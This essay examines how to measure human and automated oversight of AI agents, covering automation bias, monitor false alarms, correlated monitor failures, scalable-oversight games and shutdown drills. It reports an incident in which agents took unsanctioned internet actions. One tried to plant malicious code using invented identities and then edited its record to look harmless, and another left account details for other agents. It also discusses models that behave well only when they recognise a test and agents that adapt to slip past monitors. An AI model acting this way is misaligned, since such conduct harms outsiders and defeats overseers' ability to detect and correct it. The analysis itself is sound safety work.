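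They leave open how much of each condition is enough, because the answer depends on the context. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that experts at a 2025 seminar adopted the same four conditions. The conditions work well as a checklist for finding out why an overseer failed, but finding out how often overseers fail takes experiments.

### Watching for rare events

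People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Sterz and colleagues give the modern example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering, the oversight becomes ineffective.

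Giving overseers more to check doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases, or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the AI. That is probably a better use of their time, but it makes unexpected mistakes easier to miss. Faas and colleagues wanted to learn how to design such work, so they did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

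### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell for very experienced radiologists, though by less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

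The problem may not be specific to machines. The same paper describes an earlier experiment, led by Susanne Gaube, in which researchers gave people advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made their decisions worse whichever label it had.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the danger in a study of a current type of AI assistant. The team built CORA, a language-model assistant that cites medical sources for its answers, and asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

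Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. But the sources had a large effect on how well they resisted bad advice:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
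| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign convincing sources at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because CORA had already persuaded them. Even so, the result suggests that an AI system's explanation can make its overseers less likely to catch its mistakes.

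People are often advised to form their own opinion before they see the AI's, and Sterz and colleagues cite some evidence that this makes them less likely to be swayed by its answer. But the physicians in this study answered first and still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given one without. The trial didn't compare them with untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped.

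Other studies find much less automation bias. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations after seeing the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not change how often this happened but seemed to make these errors larger.

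These percentages are low partly because they include all the cases in which the AI was right. By the same measure, CORA's figure is only 3% (23 of 736), but when CORA was wrong and the physicians had been right, they gave up the correct answer 35% of the time. The 35% is the better guide to overseers' effective authority, because overseers are there for the cases in which the system is wrong. A more accurate system can lower the overall percentage by making fewer mistakes, even if its overseers get no better at catching them.

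### Loss of skill

Overseers may also lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people keep their expertise through practice, and that AI systems are taking over the work that provides it. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may become less able to notice what a contract has left out.

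Some direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started to use AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop, but if the doctors did become less skilled, it happened within months.

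The article recommends that overseers regularly practise working without the AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot. Work done during practice may be slower or worse, but a company could limit the harm by using old cases. For example, its overseers might process last month's invoices by hand and compare their decisions with the agents'.

### Reluctance to intervene

Even overseers who know that something is wrong may hesitate to intervene, because the downsides of a stop are immediate and easy to see. The harm it prevents never happens, so a successful stop can look like a false alarm.

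In the earlier example, a fault cost $2 million an hour and a stop cost $50,000, so the company should stop the agents if there is more than a 2.5% chance that the alert is genuine. But if managers criticise every needless stop and rarely blame anyone for waiting, an overseer might act as though a needless stop cost ten times as much, and wait until the chance is above 25%. The overseer would still have the same authority to stop the agents, but would use it only on much stronger evidence.

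Commercial pressure can have the same effect when the person overseeing an AI system is also responsible for business results. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also ensure that an AI recruitment tool treats applicants fairly. If the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look less suitable, the manager has a reason to leave the tool's choices alone. An operations manager with a daily target for processed invoices would have a similar reason not to pause the agents that process them.

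Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay more attention when they have to justify what they do. But if overseers have to file a report only when they override the system, they may leave a bad output alone to avoid writing one. A company could instead ask overseers to justify a random sample of all their decisions, including approvals.

Unclear responsibility also causes delay. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight, in which a radiologist corrects errors in individual scans, developers watch for a gradual decline in the AI's performance, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Each might notice the same problem and assume somebody else will suspend the system. Gaube and colleagues therefore say organisations must explicitly assign people to oversight. For an emergency stop, that means naming someone on every shift who can order it without permission, and agreeing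 beforehand that a needless stop made in good faith will not count against them.

### What automated overseers add

Automated monitors avoid some of these problems. They don't get tired or worry about missing a sales target, and they can check every action within seconds. At the company with 3,000 agents, only the automated monitor was fast enough to contain the spreading corruption.

However, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose the 3,000 agents take 300,000 actions a day, of which 30 (one in 10,000) are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 27 genuine alerts and about 3,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be genuine.

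In general, if b is the proportion of actions that are harmful (the base rate), s the proportion of harmful actions that the monitor catches and f the proportion of harmless actions that it flags,

proportion of alerts that are genuine = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

The table shows how the result changes with the monitor's accuracy.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Genuine alerts a day | False alerts a day | Proportion genuine |
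|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 27 | 3,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 30 | 3,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 27 | 30 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 18 | 30 | 38% |

The proportion depends mostly on how many harmless actions the monitor flags, and catching every harmful action would hardly change it. But a company often reduces false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss more harmful actions. In the last row, it misses 12 a day instead of three.

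At five minutes per alert, the first monitor creates about 250 hours of work a day, but six people on duty around the clock provide only 144. They would also learn that more than 99% of alerts are false, which would make it easy to dismiss a genuine one.

The company could let the monitor pause agents by itself, but the monitor would then make about 3,000 needless pauses a day, or one for each agent. That may be acceptable if a pause lasts a minute and delays an invoice, but not if it interrupts urgent work.

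The base rate also changes during a fault. If a bad update makes 1% of actions harmful, the first monitor raises about 2,700 genuine alerts a day and 2,970 false ones, so nearly half are genuine. A sudden rise in alerts is therefore itself evidence of a fault, and overseers should look for a shared cause.

### Ariane 5 and common-cause failure

A company might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each independently misses 10% of harmful actions, together they miss only 1%. But a single cause can make both fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

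The first Ariane 5 rocket lost both its active motion-measuring unit and the backup in this way, and it broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the software that the two units shared.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and caused an error. The calculation was useful only before lift-off, but the software kept running it for about 40 seconds of flight.

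The backup unit hit the error first and shut down. The active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later, so the rocket had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if a random hardware fault caused it, because the other unit is probably healthy. The inquiry board found that Ariane's engineers had designed mainly for such faults. The software error was a design fault, so both units had it, and the rocket shut them both down although their hardware was working. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*.

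Ground tests could have revealed the problem. But the engineers did not test the units with Ariane 5's planned flight path, and in simulations of the whole flight they replaced the real units with software models.

A backup can lose most of its benefit if even a small share of failures have a common cause. Suppose a unit and its backup each fail once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight about once in a million flights. If a tenth of the failures come from a cause that affects both units, both fail about once in 10,000 flights, or 100 times as often.

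Two AI monitors can fail together for the same reason. If each misses a proportion m of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

proportion that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the two monitors together miss 5.5%, so the second cuts the misses by slightly less than half, instead of by nine-tenths as it would if the two were independent. With a correlation of 0.9, which two versions of the same model might have, they together miss 9.1%, and the second monitor is almost useless. A weaker monitor that misses 30% by itself, but independently of the first, would cut the total to 3%.

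A second monitor bought from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

A monitor can also share errors with the system it watches. If it uses the same model as the agents, it may misread an ambiguous invoice just as they do and approve the payment. If it reads only the agents' own reports, it relies on a single source, much as the 737 MAX's software relied on one sensor. Dennehy and colleagues advise spacecraft engineers to choose different kinds of sensor, so that a faulty one can be identified. A company could check payments against the bank's records and the supplier's contract.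 A simple rule that compares the amounts in these two sources may be less capable than an AI monitor, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the agents.

### Overseeing a more capable system

Automated overseers face another difficulty if the systems they watch are more capable than they are. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tried to oversee a "Houdini" that tried to defeat the oversight.

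They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

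| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

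The estimates already include the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed 51% of the time. As with the four steps of human oversight, this assumes the steps are independent, and they acknowledge that errors in real oversight might build up or cancel out between steps.

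The success rates probably don't transfer to real systems. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively, and they say that training models to do so over time would make the test more realistic. The hidden behaviour in the programs was often obvious to humans, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Finally, the study measures how well a Guard does in a game, but a company can give its overseers other advantages, such as permissions that limit what the agents can do.

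The differences between the games are more useful than the percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because stronger models were better at writing programs that worked, rather than because they were better at hiding the harmful part. Whether an overseer can keep up therefore depends on the task as well as the gap in ability, so a company can't assume that a monitor that works for code will work for negotiations with suppliers.

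A monitor that has worked well on today's models may also be less reliable on later ones if those models become aware of monitors, which Meta's 2026 safety policy lists as a danger.

### Do people and monitors cover each other's gaps?

Defenders of combined oversight can reply that people and machines fail in different ways. Automated monitors work fast and run continuously, while people understand the context, so together they should miss very little.

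Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people working on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help.

More recent medical trials are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of physicians using AI. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the other two, AI improved the physicians' performance, but physicians with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone.

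The counts that Chanda and colleagues report help to explain why. They imply these results for the same 736 decisions:

| Who was right | Decisions | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| At least one of the physician and CORA, before the physician saw its answer | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians and CORA were both wrong in 44 decisions, or 6.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 3.7%. Their errors therefore overlapped somewhat, but each could still have corrected many of the other's mistakes. The physicians lost most of this advantage because they often couldn't tell which answer was right, and they ended up less accurate than CORA alone.

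These studies cover decisions made with AI advice, and an overseer's job can be easier. A physician has to choose one answer, whereas a company can let either a person or a monitor block a payment. If the monitor catches 90% of bad payments and people independently catch 70%, together they catch 97%. They also block more good payments together than either would alone, because a mistake by either one is enough to block a payment.

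But many companies will have people review only what the monitor flags, so the reviewers never see the bad payments it misses. The company then stops a bad payment only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer also catches it. With the same success rates, the company stops only 63% of bad payments, fewer than the monitor or the reviewers would catch alone.

The company can partly fix this by having people review a random sample of the actions the monitor passed. Reviewing 0.1% of them means about 300 reviews a day, or 25 hours' work. If the monitor misses three harmful actions a day and reviewers recognise 70% of those they see, they will find one about every 16 months. If a new fault causes 3,000 harmful actions a day that the monitor doesn't recognise, the reviewers will find about two on the first day. Random checks can reveal a widespread fault that the monitor misses, but they are very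 unlikely to catch a single disastrous action.

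## How an authority margin could be tested

Most of the figures for the company with 3,000 agents are assumptions, such as an evening response time of ten minutes. A real company would have to measure them before relying on a margin. It would also have to state its claim precisely enough for a test to prove it wrong. "We have a 50% margin" is too vague to test, because it leaves out which faults the margin covers and what counts as coping with them.

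### Writing the claim down

The table sets out a claim for one kind of fault, in which agents copy corrupted records from one another. The figures continue the earlier example, and the drill results are invented.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the company with 3,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Evenings, with six overseers and 3,000 agents on the current model. The fault starts with up to 1,000 corrupted records, which double every seven minutes at most, and up to 100 more a minute arrive from outside. Nights, database backups and agents that interfere with repairs are excluded. |
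| Acceptable outcome | No corrupted records remain 30 minutes after the fault starts |
| Interventions counted | Repairing records. Stopping the agents doesn't count, because customers need the service. |
| Safeguard assumed to have failed | The automated monitor |
| Required authority | 613 repairs a minute, starting within ten minutes |
| Available authority | 800 repairs a minute, starting within ten minutes |
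| Authority margin | 30% |
| Confidence | 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of responses fall short, based on 60 drills without a failure |

The margin depends on which outcome counts as acceptable. In the earlier calculation, a team that started after ten minutes needed about 540 repairs a minute to recover eventually, so a capacity of 800 gave it a margin of 47%. The half-hour deadline raises the requirement to 613 and cuts the margin to 30% for the same team.

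A reader can see from the exclusions where the company has no evidence or has found a problem, such as its shortfall at night. The company also needs separate claims for other harms, such as leaked customer data.

The company can test the 30% margin directly by making the fault 30% bigger. In this model the required repair rate grows in proportion to the fault, so the team should only just cope with 1,300 corrupted records and another 130 a minute from outside. NASA Goddard similarly tests hardware at temperatures more extreme than it expects during the mission.

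### Drills and injected faults

In an unannounced override drill, someone stages a problem without telling the people on duty, then measures how long they take to bring it under control. They have to notice the problem, judge it, be willing to act and then act, so the drill captures failures that tend to happen together. If they really stop some agents, the drill also tests the stop mechanism, but stopping agents can be expensive. At the $50,000 an hour used in an earlier example, 60 stops of 15 minutes each would cost $750,000.

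People who suspect a drill may stop the agents sooner than usual because nobody will blame them, or ignore the alert because it is probably another exercise. Frequent drills make both more likely.

Fault injection means causing a harmless fault on purpose. The company might add 1,000 corrupted records for fictional customers, or disconnect the automated monitor to see whether the team manages without it. Telukunta and colleagues take the idea from chaos engineering, in which operators break parts of large computer systems to check that the safeguards work "in practice rather than on paper".

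Injected faults can also measure effective authority. If the company plants 50 bad payments and the overseers block 40, they have blocked 80%. With only 50 payments, the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 90%. Planted payments may also be easier to recognise than real ones, and the test covers only the faults that someone thought of.

Testing one fault at a time is probably not enough. Telukunta and colleagues classified documented failures of AI agents in real use and found that 82% involved more than one level of the system, such as a single agent, a group of agents and the people supervising them. The company could therefore combine faults in one test, by corrupting the records and disconnecting the monitor on an evening when its most experienced engineer is away.

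### Surge tests and timed shutdowns

A surge test raises the number of requests until the overseers can't keep up. If the company relies on slowing its agents automatically, the test can check whether the slowdown starts when 100 requests are waiting. The company should also plant some requests that reviewers ought to refuse, since a team can keep its queue short by approving everything.

If the company creates the surge by copying ordinary requests, reviewers will find it easier to handle than a real one. A real fault would bring unfamiliar requests, and worried customers and suppliers might be phoning the reviewers at the same time.

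A timed shutdown should be measured from the order to stop until the last action by any agent. The company should look for that action in the records of its payment and email systems, because its list of agents will omit any it has forgotten about. A second measurement should cover the time until normal service resumes, including any time spent comparing the company's records with the bank's.

In a test, staff should send the stop command the way they would in an emergency. NASA Goddard recommends a similar rehearsal for software that engineers may need to change in flight. The engineers should make a change from the mission operations centre before launch, because uploading it through a test connector doesn't show that they could change the software after launch.

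A planned shutdown usually starts with healthy agents and recent backups, so it may go more smoothly than an emergency one. A short test can also miss problems that build up slowly. For the missions with the least tolerance for risk, NASA Goddard recommends running the flight and ground software for at least 72 hours without an error. Frequent restarts can hide faults that develop gradually, such as a program using up its memory. The company might likewise keep its agents stopped for a weekend to find out which urgent tasks fall due.

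### Searching for the worst condition

Randomly timed drills can easily miss a rare combination of circumstances. Suppose ten things, such as staffing, backups and the connection to the bank, can each be normal or abnormal, which makes 1,024 combinations. If the team fails in only one of them, 60 drills in different, randomly chosen combinations have about a 6% chance of including it.

The company could instead run all 1,024 in a simulation, then rehearse the worst few with real people. It could also pay outsiders to look for conditions in which its overseers fail. NASA Goddard prefers independent software testers because programmers who test their own code tend to try only the uses they had in mind. The team that designed the stop procedure may likewise test only the conditions it had in mind.

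This kind of search can find failures that random drills would miss, but it can't measure how often failures happen, because the searchers don't choose conditions at random. It also covers only the circumstances the company has listed, and some behaviours will be missing from any list.

### Testing as flown

NASA engineers try to "test as you fly", which means testing a spacecraft in its flight configuration. Dennehy and colleagues describe what happened when engineers did not do this with TIMED, a satellite launched in 2001. Two of its Sun sensors were attached to a panel that engineers removed to reach the inside of the spacecraft. During tests the sensors hung to one side, facing a different direction than they would in flight. After launch, the satellite tried to point the wrong side at the Sun. It survived because one of its solar panels happened to be lit.

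The parts also need to be tested together. The team behind Mars Polar Lander dropped an end-to-end test of the landing system for lack of time. The lander was lost, and investigators thought the most likely cause was that its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as contact with the ground and switched off the engines too early.

An AI company might be similarly tempted to test its stop command on 30 agents in a copy of the system, on a weekday morning, with the engineer who wrote the command in the room. Some differences from real use are unavoidable, as they are for spacecraft tested on Earth. NASA Goddard expects projects to identify each difference, work out what risk it creates and try to reduce that risk. The company could list the differences in its own test as part of its margin claim.

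Dennehy and colleagues also recommend writing down the expected results well before a test. If the company decides only after a drill that 12 minutes was quick enough, the drill hasn't tested the company's claim of ten minutes.

### Checking against an independent model

Drills measure the available authority, but the required authority of 613 repairs a minute comes from a model of how corruption spreads. If the model is wrong, a team can pass every drill and still fail during a real fault.

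Dennehy and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate group build its own model of a spacecraft, without reusing the designers' assumptions. The military satellite Polar BEAR had no such model. It worked normally for its first few months in 1986 and 1987, while each orbit took it through the Earth's shadow. Once its orbit was in constant sunlight, it began to swing, and by May 1987 it had turned upside down. Operators righted it on their third attempt. Years later, independent analysts found that the Sun's heat had probably bent the long boom meant to keep it steady.

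A second team at the AI company might estimate that corruption spreads at a rate of 0.12 a minute, where the first team had assumed 0.1. This would raise the required authority from 613 to 793 repairs a minute and reduce the margin from 30% to less than 1%. The two teams would then have to find out why they disagree, for example by watching how quickly a planted error spreads among a small group of agents.

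### What a run of clean trials can support

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember the rule when they read that an operation has a complication rate of zero. The paper recommends the 3/n shortcut for more than 30 patients, and the exact formula is better for fewer.

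| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For its most demanding missions, NASA Goddard recommends including each contingency operation in at least two simulations. Two simulations help train a team and find mistakes, but a procedure that fails most of the time could still succeed in both.

If one of the company's 60 drills fails, the upper limit rises from 5% to about 8%. The company can't leave out the failed drill. If it fixes the cause, it has changed the system, so strictly it should start counting again.

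Even 0.01% may be too high for some harms, since it would still allow 30 harmful actions among the agents' 300,000 a day. If each of 30,000 drills took 20 minutes, running them one after another, day and night, would take nearly 14 months. Software engineers met this problem long ago. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that proving such software reliable enough by statistical testing would take an exorbitant number of tests. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

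The overall figure can also hide a higher failure rate under some conditions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups such as patients of one age or sex. If only 30 of the company's 300 clean trials took place at night, the trials support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate overall, but about 10% at night.

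A result of zero failures also means little if the testers didn't look thoroughly for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers checked. In a shutdown test, testers who overlook an agent that is still running would record a failure as a success.

### Trials that are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial provides fresh evidence. Running the same AI model 300 times in nearly the same setting violates this assumption, because whatever made it behave well the first time will probably do so again. Drills that always involve the same shift and fault violate it too.

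Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios run 30 times each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

effective trials = 300 / (1 + 29ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 15%. Adding scenarios would therefore help much more than adding repetitions. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments also can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that matter.

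A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem. Suppose it recognises 80% of the 300 trials and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Only the other 60 provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials is enough. The company usually won't know what percentage the model recognises. It can make tests harder to recognise by using real past tasks and mixing them into ordinary work, but a more capable model may still notice the difference.

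Recognition can also distort results the other way, because a model that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would avoid if it believed the consequences were real.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

An accident in July 2026 produced some of the best evidence of how often AI agents might need an intervention. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running seven models through a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%.

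AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

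| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. If the runs had been independent, 10 out of 122 would put the underlying rate between about 4% and 15%, and the 44 clean runs would still allow a rate as high as nearly 7% for the other five models taken together.

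AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a test. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

A company shouldn't expect 8% of its own agents to misbehave like this. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had also misconfigured some tasks, so agents wrongly believed they had to exceed the tasks' limits to solve them. But some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

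The 10 runs measure the demand for intervention but show little about AISI's capacity to intervene, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these agents as they worked. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. That response was fast, but it is only one case, and the agents had not tried to attack AISI's own systems. The maintainer who refused the malicious code did not work for AISI, so the refusal is not evidence about AISI's authority.

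AISI now plans to introduce monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen. It could start to measure capacity as well as demand by repeating the challenge in a closed copy of the internet with that monitoring on, and counting how many unsanctioned actions were blocked before they took effect.

No developer, auditor or regulator appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill in 2026, or a measurement of how many interventions its overseers can handle, though some may do this work privately. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 publicly described deployments of AI agents and put all of them in the lowest of five maturity bands. But they used their own scale and public information, so a company with good drills it never disclosed could still score badly. Most public response times come from incidents, which over-represent the occasions when oversight went wrong.

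### When a margin expires

A margin measured in January may be gone by June. If the load on oversight doubles every d months and the company's capacity stays the same, a margin of m lasts

d × log₂(1 + m) months

With a doubling time of four months, a 100% margin lasts four months and a 25% margin lasts about six weeks. A 300% margin lasts only eight months, because each doubling of capacity adds four months.

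The four-month figure comes from *When AI builds itself* (2026), in which Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. Applying this rate to oversight is an assumption. Agents that can work alone for longer may ask for help less often, which would reduce the load. But each alert may also take longer to investigate, because the agent has done more by then, and a company that trusts its agents with longer tasks may well run more of them.

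A company can replace the assumption with its own records of how many requests and alerts arrive and how long each takes. If the load grows by 10% a month, a 25% margin lasts a little over two months. The company should also track how fast harm can spread. If faster agents doubled the rate at which corruption spreads in the example, the required repair rate would nearly quadruple, from 613 to about 2,260 a minute.

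A claim should lapse immediately after some changes, such as a new model, wider permissions or the loss of experienced staff. NASA Goddard recommends requalifying even hardware that has flown before if a new mission will use it differently. AISI's accident shows how easily an organisation can miss the need to reassess. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

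Engineers sometimes leave room for growth from the start. NASA Goddard recommends keeping 30% of a spacecraft's processor time free at launch, partly because most missions outlast their planned lifetime and need software updates. That is a margin of 43% over the 70% in use. A margin of that size would last about two months at the assumed rate of growth in AI oversight.

Expiry also limits how much evidence a company can collect. The claim in the example rests on 60 evening drills, which take 60 days at one per evening, but a 30% margin lasts only about 46 days. By then the company has run only enough drills to support a claim of a 6.5% failure rate, and its staff have learned to expect a drill every evening. It could run shorter tests of the automated parts many times a day and save the full drills for testing the staff. Otherwise it needs a bigger margin or has to add agents more slowly.

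## What resists being measured

More drills would make the company's 30% margin more reliable, but only for the fault the company rehearses. Drills don't reveal some other things that determine whether oversight is sufficient. Some critics go further and offer proofs that nobody can control advanced AI at all.

### Behaviour that nobody has listed

An authority margin is the smallest margin in any condition of the envelope. One argument holds that nobody can know it for AI agents:

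1. To find the smallest margin, someone has to examine every condition, including every way the agents might behave.
2. Agents that write text and code can behave in ways that nobody has thought of.
3. The worst behaviour may be one of these.
4. The company therefore can't know its smallest margin.

If this is right, the calculated margin is only an upper limit, because adding a condition can lower the minimum but never raise it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes a similar point about worst cases, that the usual choice of human extinction as the worst AI could do leaves out futures full of suffering.

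The company can at least estimate how often it will meet a new kind of incident. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime code-breaking puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at about 40/1,000, or 4%. The estimate doesn't show how harmful the new kind would be, and it assumes that future incidents will arise in the same way as past ones.

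A better response is to list what the agents can reach instead of what they might do. If they can affect the outside world only through a payment system, a database and an email server, limits on those three, such as the earlier cap of $2 million an hour on payments, also apply to behaviour that nobody predicted.

But such limits work only for harm that grows with the amount of use. If a company limits an agent to ten emails an hour, one of those emails may still persuade an employee to hand over a password. A cap on messages would not have limited the harm if the maintainer in AISI's incident had accepted the agent's malicious code.

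The list of routes can also have gaps, as OpenAI found when its agents reached the internet. But it is much shorter than a list of behaviours, and engineers can check it. The company can therefore cap most financial losses, but not harm that depends on how people react to a message.

### Agents that adapt to their overseers

Past failure rates predict future ones only if the causes of failure stay the same. Suppose there are ten ways to disguise a bad payment, and a company's monitor detects nine of them. If bad payments use all ten equally often, the monitor catches 90%. If an agent discovers the tenth and uses only that, the monitor catches none of its bad payments. More testing beforehand would only have made the 90% estimate more precise.

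Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, measured a similar gap in a simple model. An AI assistant submits small programs, and a gatekeeper decides whether each one would ever perform a forbidden operation. He generated 2.2 million random programs of four to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of them unsafe. One kind of gatekeeper ran each program for a fixed number of steps and allowed it if it hadn't performed the forbidden operation by then. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

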